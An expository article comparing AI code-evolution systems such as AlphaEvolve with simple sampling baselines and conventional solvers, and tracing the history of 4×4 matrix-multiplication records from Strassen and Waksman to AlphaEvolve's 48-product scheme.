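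The detailed results favor AlphaEvolve more than the headline result does. Sequential sampling fell short of AlphaEvolve on five problems, and on all five it also fell short of the best value known before AlphaEvolve. The largest gap is in the kissing number, the maximum number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. In 11 dimensions both baselines reached 438, about a quarter below AlphaEvolve's 593, and ShinkaEvolve scored lower than both. Gideoni and colleagues observe that language models often write down a set of spheres directly and, at least at first, don't extend a known construction. They think AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. Nobody outside Google can tell whether its lead on these five problems comes from the budget, the knowledge or the method.

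To see how the comparison changes with the budget, they generated more programs than $20 would buy, including 2,000 per problem for random sampling. If c of n programs match ShinkaEvolve's value, the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one of them is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If only one program in 2,000 succeeds, a random selection of 1,000 has a 50% chance of including it. Estimated this way, the baselines compared well with ShinkaEvolve at every budget up to $20. The extra programs did not change the results much. Sequential sampling caught up with ShinkaEvolve on circle packing, but random sampling improved only from 1.535 to 1.529 on the first autocorrelation inequality, where the old record was 1.5098.

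### Agents, Kaggle and programming contests

Gideoni and colleagues also compared the methods on tasks with noisier scores, including the design of agent scaffolds, which are programs that answer a question through a series of calls to a language model. ShinkaEvolve, an older system called ADAS, and random sampling each designed scaffolds for questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each method selected its best scaffold using the 2024 questions, and the researchers then tested that scaffold on the 2025 questions.

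All three winners did worse than majority voting, a scaffold that needs no search. It asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. The winners' accuracy dropped by more than 10% between the two years, compared with about 5% for majority voting. The extra drop probably came from picking winners by luck. During the search, each scaffold answered the 30 questions only three times. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it takes about 60 rounds to get the standard deviation of the accuracy down to 0.5 percentage points. With three rounds it would be about 2.2 points (0.5 × √20), and the best of 50 equally good scaffolds would look about 5 points better than it really was. When they retested the winners ten times, ShinkaEvolve's winner had a 49% chance of beating random sampling's in a single run.

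Retesting only the most promising candidates on a larger set of trials before the final choice led to a better scaffold. With this change, random sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

In ten machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, each method had 24 hours and one graphics processor. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a code-evolution system designed for Kaggle, in six of the ten, and the two methods would have won five medals each. Random sampling beat AIDE in only two and would have won three medals. Here the baselines also needed the language model to repair programs that crashed, because first drafts almost never ran.

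In their last test, Gideoni and colleagues used ten tasks from ALE-Bench, a set of hard optimisation tasks. Each method could write 50 programs per task, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight tasks. A budget that small suits the baselines, because ShinkaEvolve often edits part of a file instead of writing a whole new program, and on the mathematical problems it improved slowly at first.

Feeding earlier programs back to the model seems to help. Sequential sampling, which does this, did better than random sampling on four of the nine mathematical problems and worse on two, and it did better in seven of the ten Kaggle competitions. Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge that sequential sampling is a simplified form of code evolution. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against the more elaborate parts of these systems, such as rules for choosing which programs to build on, than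 against code evolution itself.

### Hints in the prompt

Gideoni and colleagues offer two explanations for why the simple methods did so well, one of which is that earlier comparisons gave different systems different prompts.

One test of how much the prompt matters used circle packing, where the task is to place 26 circles of any size in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt includes the best known value, suggestions about where to put large and small circles, and the names of suitable optimisation routines. ShinkaEvolve found its best known packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that just stated the task and the rules.

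Six runs are weak evidence that the prompt made a difference. If it made none, and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, all three runs with hints would be among those four by chance one time in five (4/20 = 0.2, one-sided Fisher test).

The other prompt tests are also small, but they suggest the right hint depends on the method. When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt to the baselines, random sampling's score fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and sequential sampling's fell from 2.6359 to 2.621. They suspect someone wrote the hints after seeing ShinkaEvolve's particular mistakes.

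Random sampling did much better with a different hint, a function that calculates the best radii for any given set of centres. In an earlier version of the study, it had this function and found the same packing as ShinkaEvolve with 1,000 samples. Finding the radii is the easy part of the problem. Once the centres are fixed, each radius can be at most the distance to the nearest wall, and any two radii can add up to at most the distance between their centres. These conditions are linear, so standard software finds the best radii almost instantly. The search then has to find only the 52 coordinates of the centres, instead of all 78 numbers. ShinkaEvolve had a rougher version of this function in its starting program, so a method that started from an empty file would have been at a disadvantage even with the same prompt.

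Circle packing has become too easy to separate good systems from mediocre ones. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search* describes a search that reached AlphaEvolve's value after 120 iterations. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) reports beating AlphaEvolve's published values for 26 and 32 circles with a freely available model, at about a tenth of the cost of leading commercial models.

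### The choice of search space

The second explanation is that the search space sets a ceiling on the result, and most methods reach it. Gideoni and colleagues' main example is the uncertainty inequality, which concerns a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, the function that describes f as a mixture of waves. Let A(f) be the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. For functions that are symmetric about zero, and for which neither f nor f̂ is positive at zero, the product A(f) · A(f̂) cannot be arbitrarily small. The problem is to find the largest number C for which

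A(f) · A(f̂) ≥ C

always holds. Any suitable function gives an upper limit on C, because C cannot exceed the product for that function. A better function is one with a smaller product.

In 2017 Gonçalves, Oliveira e Silva and Steinerberger looked at functions of the form

f(x) = e^(−πx²) · [α₀H₀(z) + α₁H₄(z) + α₂H₈(z) + α₃H₁₂(z)], with z = √(2π) · x,

where the H's are Hermite polynomials, a standard sequence of polynomials. These functions are their own Fourier transforms, so the product is simply A(f)². The mathematicians chose the four coefficients numerically and got 0.3523.

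Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve search the same family and got 0.3521. The search space was very small, with only two free numbers, because the condition f(0) = 0 fixes one of the four coefficients and multiplying all of them by the same positive number doesn't change where f is negative. So it is not surprising that ShinkaEvolve and both baselines also found 0.3521.

Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight coefficients instead of four and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods found 0.3482. This improvement is about 20 times as large as the one from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and it came from a person changing the set-up.

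However, 0.3482 may not be a record. Like Novikov and colleagues, Gideoni and colleagues took the 2017 figure of 0.3523 as the best earlier bound, and they did not compare 0.3482 with later work on the inequality. Whether it is a record doesn't affect the comparison between the methods, since they all used the same two search spaces.

They also conclude that the search space matters far more than the search method, but their evidence supports this only for small search spaces. In three further tests they made the spaces smaller, and the methods again reached nearly identical values. When they limited the circles to a radius of 0.1, for example, all three methods got 2.514. Such ties are expected, because almost any competent search will find the best point in a small space. The methods differed more in a larger space when searching for the best step function for the second autocorrelation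 inequality. With only ten steps allowed, ShinkaEvolve got 0.868 and the baselines 0.867. With any number of steps allowed, ShinkaEvolve got 0.8955 and random sampling 0.8739. Removing the limit improved ShinkaEvolve's result about four times as much as random sampling's, so the method mattered here too.

A person usually chooses the search space. In a discussion of packing problems, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* warns against assuming that AlphaEvolve will find every idea that seems obvious to a person, and recommends that people work with the system.

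A small project at MIT and ETH Zürich illustrates how much people decide in advance. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) tried to fit as many ones as possible into a grid of zeros and ones, without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine crossings. They used OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve. They chose grids over the more usual graphs because language models handle graphs poorly, designed a scoring rule with bonuses for matching or beating the best grid so far, and told the model to avoid purely random search. They also switched to a stronger model after the first phase because they found that cheap models could write a basic program but not refine it enough.

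For three grid sizes, they found grids that reach a known upper limit, which settles the exact maximum. For 41 others, they gave what they believe are the first explicit lower bounds. They also tried seven sizes whose maximum was already known, and reached it in four.

Each size cost $15 to $30, so plain sampling with the same scoring rule would have cost at most about $1,500 for all 51 sizes. Bhan and colleagues report no such comparison, so we can't tell whether evolution was needed. Three of the seven successful programs they print work by removing some 1s at random and greedily adding others, which a programmer could easily write by hand.

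### Conventional solvers

For many geometric problems, an obvious competitor uses no language model at all. A global optimisation solver is general-purpose software that accepts a problem written as formulas. For circle packing, let circle i have its centre at (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radius rᵢ. The user asks the solver to maximise the sum of the radii under these conditions:

- rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ, so that every circle stays inside the square;
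- (xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)² for every pair, so that no two circles overlap.

The solver looks for good packings by improving random starting points. It also divides the possible positions and radii into regions, calculates a limit on how good any packing in each region could be, and discards regions that cannot beat the best packing found so far.

In *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) tried two unmodified solvers, the commercial Xpress and the open-source SCIP, on three kinds of problem from the AlphaEvolve papers. The solvers improved on five of AlphaEvolve's values.

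| Problem | AlphaEvolve | Solvers | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 circles in a square, sum of radii ↑ | 2.93794 | 2.93957 | 0.06% |
| 11 hexagons in a hexagon, side length ↓ | 3.93010 | 3.92485 | 0.13% |
| 12 hexagons in a hexagon, side length ↓ | 3.94192 | 3.94165 | 0.007% |
| 16 points in the plane, squared distance ratio ↓ | 12.88927 | 12.88924 | 0.0002% |
| 14 points in space, squared distance ratio ↓ | 4.16585 | 4.16578 | 0.002% |

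The goal in the distance problem is to place points so that the ratio of the largest distance between any two points to the smallest is as low as possible. For 16 points in the plane, the solvers, ShinkaEvolve and the two sampling baselines all found the same value, apart from rounding. Since such different methods reached this value, it may well be the best possible.

Some of these improvements are tiny, and solvers normally allow small violations of the conditions, which can make a solution look slightly better than it is. Berthold and colleagues therefore checked all their solutions with the AlphaEvolve team's validation code.

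The solvers often took only minutes on the hexagons. A longer follow-up, *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (Berthold, Kamp and colleagues, 2026), typically allowed 5,000 seconds for searches from random starting points and 10,000 seconds for the global search, a little over four hours in total on a single processor core. Its best results came from running up to five solver configurations per problem, which adds up to about a day on one core. That is a small budget, although a matched comparison is impossible without knowing how much computing AlphaEvolve used.

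Solvers also depend on human work. Describing circle packing to a solver takes only textbook formulas, though Berthold and colleagues added a redundant condition on the circles' total area because it helped the solver. For hexagons, they needed a condition to ensure that two rotated shapes don't overlap, which takes some training in optimisation to derive. They also knew which values to beat, and they credit language-model systems with drawing attention to these old problems. Two of the five researchers work for FICO, which sells Xpress, so they have an interest in showing that solvers do well. But the free solver, SCIP, also found the 32-circle packing.

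A solver can in principle prove that a solution is optimal, which code evolution alone cannot do, but for most of these problems solvers cannot produce the proof in practice. In circle packing, the circles' total area, π times the sum of the squared radii, cannot exceed the square's area of 1, so the sum of n radii is at most √(n/π). For 32 circles this bound is 3.19, which is 8.6% above the sum for the best known packing.

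This baseline works only for problems that can be written as formulas of a manageable size. It would not have produced a scheduling rule for Google's data centres, and Berthold and colleagues did not try it on the autocorrelation inequalities or the kissing number. Where it does apply, it is a tougher comparison than another language-model system, as the conventional search was for AlphaDev's sorting kernels. The two approaches also overlap. When the developer of OpenEvolve ran OpenEvolve on the 26-circle problem, the final program called a standard numerical optimiser from a Python library.

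### Where the more elaborate method won

At equal compute, AlphaEvolve beat a version of itself without evolution. This fits with Gideoni and colleagues' results, because that version never received its earlier programs as input, which made it much like random sampling, the weaker of their two baselines.

In *Algorithm Discovery with LLMs*, Surina, Mansouri and colleagues (2025) trained the language model during the search. Their system, EvoTune, takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and adjusts the model to make the answer with the better-scoring program more likely. They compared it with FunSearch-style evolution without this training on bin packing, the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) and a puzzle in which blocks have to cover a grid. They used three small language models and ran every combination ten times, which makes the results much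 more reliable than comparisons based on one to three runs.

When each method had produced 22,400 programs, EvoTune's 50 best were closer to the optimum on average in all nine combinations of task and model. Their average gap to the optimum was 5% to 14% smaller for bin packing, 5% to 15% smaller for the block puzzle and at most about 1% smaller for the travelling salesman problem. EvoTune also did better on new test cases.

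This comparison gives both methods the same number of programs, but EvoTune uses additional compute for training. Surina and colleagues acknowledge this but leave the trade-off for later work. In eight of the nine combinations in their table, EvoTune did at least as well with 16,000 programs as evolution alone did with 22,400, though some of these differences are within the margin of error. By this rough estimate, EvoTune needs less total compute if its training takes less than generating and testing about 6,400 programs. Because the baseline was also an evolutionary search, the result supports training but provides little evidence on whether evolution beats plain sampling.

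The same limitation applies to Assumpção and colleagues' comparison of their system, CodeEvolve, with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. All three used the same language model and the same number of evaluations. CodeEvolve found the best solution on six of nine problems and also had the best average on six. Beating ShinkaEvolve is less impressive now that sequential sampling has done so on four of nine problems in another study, although some of the problems differed between the two studies.

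Assumpção and colleagues also removed parts of CodeEvolve one at a time and concluded that its best results depend on the parts working together. Gideoni and colleagues, by contrast, suspect that many such parts are redundant. Both may be right, because removing a part from a system designed around it can worsen the results even if a simpler system, designed without that part, would have worked just as well.

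A remaining objection is that $20 is too little to test evolution fairly. An elaborate system might overtake plain sampling only after thousands of programs, once sampling has stopped finding anything new. Gideoni and colleagues reply that a very simple code-evolution system was competitive with AlphaEvolve, at hundreds of dollars per experiment, in a 2026 study by Tsoukalas and colleagues on computer-checked proofs of open mathematical statements. Several of AlphaEvolve's developers took part in that study, so they are unlikely to have run AlphaEvolve badly. However, searching for a proof is a different task from searching for a better packing or a larger set of spheres. For the kissing number, where the simple methods did worst, nobody seems to have published a comparison at a budget anywhere near large enough to settle the question.

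## Was Strassen's 49 the right record for AlphaEvolve to beat?

In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method from 1969. Strassen's 49 is the right comparison for methods that also work when the entries are themselves matrices. For plain numbers, it was never the record, because Shmuel Winograd had published a method with 48 multiplications a year before Strassen, and Abraham Waksman got it down to 46 in 1970. Igor Kaporin also appears to have published a 48-multiplication method of the same kind as AlphaEvolve's six months before AlphaEvolve's.

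### Strassen's method

The textbook method computes each entry of a 2 × 2 product C = AB as a sum of two products, such as c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The four entries take eight multiplications. Strassen multiplies sums and differences of entries instead:

- p₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- p₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- p₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- p₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- p₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
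- p₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

Adding and subtracting these seven products gives all four entries:

- c₁₁ = p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇
- c₁₂ = p₃ + p₅
- c₂₁ = p₂ + p₄
- c₂₂ = p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆

For example, c₁₂ = p₃ + p₅ = a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, which leaves the textbook formula. Strassen's method uses one fewer multiplication than the textbook method, but it uses 18 additions and subtractions instead of four.

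Strassen's method can multiply two 4 × 4 matrices by cutting each one into four 2 × 2 blocks and treating the blocks as the entries of a 2 × 2 matrix. This takes seven products of blocks. Each is itself a 2 × 2 matrix product that takes seven multiplications of numbers, for a total of 7 × 7 = 49. The textbook method takes 64.

Strassen's method is a scheme, meaning a list of products that each multiply a weighted sum of A's entries by a weighted sum of B's entries. The smallest number of products that any scheme needs is the tensor rank of the matrix product. The rank doesn't count additions or multiplications by fixed numbers such as ½. Mathematicians have proved that the rank is 7 for 2 × 2 matrices, but nobody knows it for 4 × 4 matrices. Each new 4 × 4 scheme gives only an upper limit on the rank.

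### Methods that work only on numbers

Strassen's method works on blocks because it always keeps the factor from A on the left and the factor from B on the right. The order makes no difference when multiplying numbers, but it does for matrices. Let X be the 2 × 2 matrix with a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere, and let Y have its only 1 in the bottom left corner. Then XY has its only 1 in the top left corner, and YX has its only 1 in the bottom right.

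Winograd's method from 1968 breaks this rule. To multiply a row (a₁, a₂) by a column (b₁, b₂), it starts from

(a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) = a₁a₂ + a₁b₁ + b₂a₂ + b₂b₁.

When the entries are numbers, b₂a₂ equals a₂b₂, so subtracting a₁a₂ and b₁b₂ leaves the desired result, a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. This takes three multiplications instead of two, but a₁a₂ depends only on the row, so the method computes it once and reuses it for every column. It likewise reuses b₁b₂ for every row. In the 4 × 4 case, each of the 16 entries needs two of the products on the left, which makes 32. The row products add eight and the column products add another eight, for a total of 48.

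Waksman reduced the total to 46 multiplications, with a method that has to divide by 2. In 2019, Rosowski published a method that also takes 46 and needs no division. Both methods rely on swapping the factors in a product, so they fail when the entries are matrix blocks. Rosowski's method takes fewer multiplications than AlphaEvolve's, which takes 48, but it solves an easier problem.

Blocks matter because they let a scheme for small matrices multiply matrices of any size. To multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the method cuts each into a 4 × 4 grid of 1,024 × 1,024 blocks, applies the scheme, and computes each block product the same way. After six rounds, the blocks are single numbers. A scheme with 48 products takes 48⁶ multiplications, or 12.2 billion. Strassen's method takes 49⁶, or 13.8 billion, and the textbook method takes 68.7 billion.

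With the 48-multiplication method, the total number of multiplications grows by a factor of 48 each time the number of rows n grows by a factor of 4, so it equals n to the power log₄48 ≈ 2.792. For Strassen's method the exponent is log₄49 ≈ 2.807. Waksman's method has no such exponent because it can't multiply blocks. A program could still use it in the last round, where the entries are numbers, which would reduce the total for Strassen's method by 6% regardless of matrix size.

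### One size, several records

The schemes that work on blocks differ in which numbers they allow. AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme is correct only modulo 2, where twice anything is zero. A scheme that works modulo 2 can therefore leave an extra term such as 2a₁₁b₁₂ in its result, but with ordinary numbers that term would make the answer wrong.

AlphaEvolve's scheme contains the imaginary unit i, the square root of −1. A month after its release, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) presented an equivalent scheme whose coefficients are ordinary fractions. It works in any number system in which division by 2 is possible.

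| Method | Multiplications | Works on blocks | Numbers allowed | Exponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | No | Any | None |
| Strassen applied twice, 1969 | 49 | Yes | Any | 2.807 |
| Waksman, 1970 | 46 | No | Those that allow division by 2 | None |
| Rosowski, 2019 | 46 | No | Any | None |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | Yes | Modulo 2 | 2.777, modulo 2 only |
| Kaporin, 2024 | 48 | Yes | Complex | 2.792 |
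| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | Yes | Complex | 2.792 |
| Dumas and colleagues, 2025 | 48 | Yes | Those that allow division by 2 | 2.792 |

### The first improvement in 56 years?

Novikov and colleagues claimed that for 56 years nobody had found a scheme of rank below 49 over any field of characteristic 0. To a specialist, both technical terms limit the claim. "Rank" counts only schemes that keep the factors in order, which excludes the methods of Winograd, Waksman and Rosowski. "Characteristic 0" means that repeatedly adding 1 to itself never gives 0, which excludes AlphaTensor's 47.

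Their next sentence, that AlphaEvolve is the first method to find a rank-48 algorithm for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, is easier to misread. Complex numbers commute, so someone who only wants to multiply two such matrices can use Waksman's method, which needs 46 multiplications. Some news coverage left out the word "rank" and reported the first progress on 4 × 4 matrices since Strassen. Without that word, the claim is wrong, because Waksman published his method a year after Strassen published his.

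In *New 4x4 algorithm found*, a thread on the Julia programming language's forum, a participant suggested adding "complex-valued" to the title and asked whether something better was already known for real matrices. Waksman's scheme, with 46 multiplications, was better for a single product of two matrices of real numbers, but Strassen's was still the best known when the entries were themselves blocks of real numbers.

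Kaporin's result is a more serious problem for the claim because it is in the same setting as AlphaEvolve's. His paper appeared in a Russian mathematics journal in November 2024. In *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026) credit it with an algorithm that uses complex coefficients to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications. Dumas and colleagues mention it in a footnote as a similar result announced earlier, and it is the only earlier 48-multiplication algorithm for blocks that they note.

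*The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, from the research group Epoch AI's list of unsolved mathematical problems for AI systems, credits AlphaEvolve, not Kaporin, with the first scheme using 48 multiplications over the complex numbers. One possible reason for caution about Kaporin's scheme is that Kaporin searched by numerical least squares, which produces approximate coefficients, and a scheme counts towards the rank only if it is exact. But Moran and colleagues treat the scheme as a genuine algorithm and prove a theorem about it, which they are unlikely to have done if it were only approximate. On this evidence, the record in AlphaEvolve's setting was probably already 48 in May 2025, and AlphaEvolve matched it with a different scheme.

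### A rational scheme in disguise

The proof that the two schemes are different uses equivalent constructions. Take three invertible matrices U, V and W. Since V and its inverse cancel,

(U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) = U⁻¹(AB)W.

So anyone can transform A and B, apply a scheme to the transformed matrices, and undo the transformation to get AB. The transformations only change which weighted sums the scheme multiplies, so the result is a new scheme with the same number of products. The new scheme can look misleadingly different. Dumas and colleagues use a U that contains i to turn Strassen's scheme, which needs only whole numbers, into one full of complex coefficients.

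Dumas and colleagues suspected that a transformation could make AlphaEvolve's scheme rational, and looked for one. Trying transformations on all 48 products at once would have been hard, but the scheme has many symmetries, which are transformations that only shuffle its products. Applying a group of 32 symmetries to one product generates 16 of the 48, and applying it to another generates the remaining 32. Four symmetries generate the whole group, so the researchers only had to find a transformation that made two products and four symmetries rational. The same approach worked for AlphaEvolve's scheme for multiplying a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 matrix, which also used complex numbers and had reduced the record from 66 products to 63.

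Moran and colleagues replaced this guided search with a general test. Each product in a scheme has three tables of coefficients, one for A, one for B and one for the result. Multiplying the three tables together gives a matrix, and an equivalent scheme with real coefficients can exist only if a single transformation makes all 48 of these matrices real. Such a transformation doesn't change the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so if that sum is not a real number for even one product, no real version exists. The full test requires solving systems of linear equations. Moran and colleagues used it to recover the rational versions of AlphaEvolve's two schemes and to prove that Kaporin's scheme has no real version.

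AlphaEvolve's scheme therefore cannot be a transformed copy of Kaporin's. Once Dumas and colleagues had rewritten it with rational coefficients, it also broke Strassen's record of 49 for schemes with real coefficients, which Kaporin's could not do. A complex scheme gives correct answers for real matrices, but its intermediate steps involve complex numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications. A scheme with 48 complex products can therefore take up to 144 real multiplications, more than double the textbook method's 64, while the rational version takes only 48. The rational version gives AlphaEvolve a stronger claim to breaking a 56-year record than the one Novikov and colleagues made.

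### Fewer multiplications, more additions

The rank doesn't count additions, but a computer still has to do them. With every sum written out, AlphaEvolve's scheme takes 1,264 additions, compared with 318 for Strassen's method applied twice. Both counts can be reduced, because many of the sums share parts that a program can compute once. Applied twice, Strassen's method as he published it takes 198 additions, and a later variant by Winograd takes 165. For the rational version of AlphaEvolve's scheme, Dumas and colleagues used software that finds shared parts to reduce the number of additions and multiplications by constants from 1,216 to 315. The lowest count in their later paper is 230. Optimising both sides thus narrows the gap from a factor of four to a factor of 1.4.

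Whether saving one product is worth the extra additions depends on the size of the blocks. Multiplying two blocks with b rows by the textbook method takes 2b³ − b² operations, and adding them takes only b². Replacing two rounds of Winograd's variant with one round of the cheapest 48 scheme saves one block product and costs 65 more block additions, so it reduces the number of operations if

2b³ − b² > 65b².

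This holds for blocks with more than 33 rows, or matrices with more than 132. For the version with 315 operations, the matrices need more than about 300 rows.

If the program repeats the scheme all the way down to single numbers, an addition counts as much as a multiplication. Multiplying two n × n matrices then takes about 8.2 × n^2.792 operations with the 48-multiplication scheme that has the fewest additions, and 6 × n^2.807 with Winograd's variant of Strassen's algorithm. The 48-multiplication scheme needs fewer operations only when the matrices have more than about a billion rows. A well-designed program stops repeating the scheme much earlier and multiplies the remaining blocks by the textbook method.

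Operation counts are also a poor guide to running time. To add two large blocks, a processor reads two numbers from memory and writes one back for every addition. But when it multiplies blocks with 1,000 rows, it can use each number a thousand times after loading it. If an addition took 20 times as long as an operation inside a block product, the 48-product scheme with the fewest additions would start to save time at about 2,600 rows instead of 132. Even then, one round can save at most one product in 49, or about 2% of the running time.

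Dumas and colleagues have published no running times for their schemes. They point out that a fast program would still need an order of operations that saves temporary memory and uses the processor's cache well. Standard numerical libraries mostly use the textbook method because its memory access is efficient. The timings of AlphaTensor's hardware-specific algorithms had already shown that neither count determines which method is faster.

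Accuracy also matters in practice. Computers round most results, and fast methods add and subtract numbers that later cancel, which magnifies the rounding errors. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, searched for an equivalent of their rational scheme with smaller errors. They measured the size of the input matrices by the sum of the squares of their entries. On this measure, each time the number of rows doubles, the guaranteed limit on the error grows by a factor of 6.8 for Strassen's method and 5.0 for the new version. When they measured the input by its largest entry instead, Strassen's method had a slightly better guarantee.

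In tests on random matrices, the new version was almost always more accurate than the other fast methods tested. It takes 284 additions and multiplications by constants, compared with 230 for the version that needs the fewest. Dumas and colleagues believe it is the most accurate known method with an exponent below the textbook method's 3. Accuracy may turn out to be a better reason than speed to use a 48-multiplication scheme.

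### Conventional search after AlphaTensor

A conventional method beat one of AlphaTensor's records within days. Besides the 47 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices, Fawzi and colleagues had reported 96 for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2, two fewer than the previous record. Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer of the University of Linz then posted a scheme with 95. They rewrote AlphaTensor's 96 products, without a neural network, until they could remove one.

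They soon developed this idea into a general method, the flip graph. In the notation of AlphaTensor's game, each product in a scheme is a piece u ⊗ v ⊗ w, in which u describes the weighted sum of A's entries, v the sum of B's entries, and w the places in the result where the product goes. If two pieces share a factor, the search can rewrite them without changing their total:

u ⊗ v ⊗ w + u ⊗ v′ ⊗ w′ = u ⊗ (v + v′) ⊗ w + u ⊗ v′ ⊗ (w′ − w).

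This rewriting step, called a flip, keeps the number of products the same. Occasionally a series of flips leads to two pieces that share two factors, and the search can then merge them:

u ⊗ v ⊗ w + u ⊗ v ⊗ w′ = u ⊗ v ⊗ (w + w′).

The program starts from a known scheme, even the textbook one, and makes random flips until a merger becomes possible, which leaves the scheme with one fewer product. Each flip takes little compute and always produces another correct scheme. AlphaTensor has to build a scheme from scratch, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* reports that it can have more than 10¹² options at each move, even in fairly simple cases.

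For 5 × 5 matrices of ordinary numbers, a search using flip graphs reduced the record from 98 multiplications to 97 in 2022. Moosbauer and Michael Poole lowered it to 93 in February 2025 by searching only among schemes with a threefold symmetry, which makes the search much smaller. A few months later, Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on this size, and it matched the 93 from this strong conventional search but did not beat it.

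Flip-graph searches had not found a 48-multiplication scheme for 4 × 4 matrices, and their search space may explain why. They usually work modulo 2 first and then try to convert the scheme to whole numbers. Moran and colleagues proved that no scheme equivalent to AlphaEvolve's has only whole-number coefficients, so a search restricted to whole numbers could not have found it. The same applies to AlphaTensor's search for ordinary numbers, which used only small whole-number coefficients. AlphaEvolve evolved programs that look for schemes by numerical optimisation, and these schemes could include halves and complex numbers. Some of its advantage over the earlier searches probably came from this freedom and not from the language model. Kaporin's numerical search, which also allowed complex numbers but used no language model, reached 48 too.

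### The records in 2026

The best known rank for 4 × 4 matrices is still 48 for both complex and rational numbers, according to Epoch AI. The University of Lille's online catalogue lists the rational scheme as its current best. Epoch AI includes finding a rank-47 scheme among its unsolved problems. It thinks 48 is unlikely to be the minimum, but says someone might find a rank-47 scheme just by using more computing power, which would teach mathematicians nothing.

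For the largest matrices, schemes of this size have not held the record for decades. Mathematicians write ω for the smallest exponent that any method can achieve. It is at least 2 because a product of matrices with n rows has n² entries to write down. By 1979 they had proved that ω is below 2.792, the exponent that AlphaEvolve's scheme gives. In 1986 Strassen introduced the laser method, which Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) credits with lowering the upper bound to 2.48. Every improvement since has used it.

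AlphaEvolve contributed to the latest of these improvements. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) proved that ω < 2.371177. The previous bound, from *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* (2024), was 2.371339. Three of the mathematicians who set that record, Josh Alman, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Renfei Zhou, worked with Google DeepMind on the new one, so the comparison is unlikely to have overlooked an earlier result.

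The laser method starts from a large computation that is known to be cheap and extracts many separate matrix products from it. Someone has to decide which parts of the computation to keep, and these decisions come down to choosing a large set of probabilities. They determine two quantities, E, which measures how many matrix products survive, and M, which measures how large they are. Any number Ω that satisfies

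E + M · Ω ≥ 2^(ℓ−1) · log₂(q + 2)

is an upper limit on ω. Here q and ℓ are whole numbers fixed in advance, and ℓ sets how many levels of detail the decisions have. The aim is to choose the probabilities that allow the smallest Ω. A computer can search for them by any means, because mathematicians only have to check the final choice to have a proof.

The previous record used ℓ = 3, which leaves about 25,000 numbers to choose. Dupont and colleagues reformulated the problem to run on parallel hardware with ℓ = 4 and about 7 million numbers. Their optimisation program, based on standard machine-learning techniques, lowered the limit by 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then improved the program, and the total gain rose to 0.000162. So about 60% of the improvement came from the team's reformulation and program, and about 40% from AlphaEvolve's changes. This split is more informative than most reports of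 AI records, but it doesn't show how much further the team would have got by tuning the program themselves.

None of this makes any computer faster. Moran and colleagues note that many of the methods behind the best exponents help only with astronomically large matrices. The new limit is also a small step for the laser method. With the starting computation used in *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication*, the method cannot prove that ω is below 2.3078, and the improvement of 0.000162 closed about 0.25% of the gap between the previous limit and that value.

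## How can one find out what was already known?

Even a specialist list can miss an earlier result, as Epoch AI's seems to have done with Kaporin's 48-multiplication scheme. Checking that FunSearch's 512-point cap set is valid is easier, because a computer can go through all 130,816 pairs of points and confirm that the third point on each pair's line is not in the set. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) points out that the existence of such a set is a finite statement, which a computation can settle. The claim that nobody had previously found more than 496 points is historical, so it can't be checked this way.

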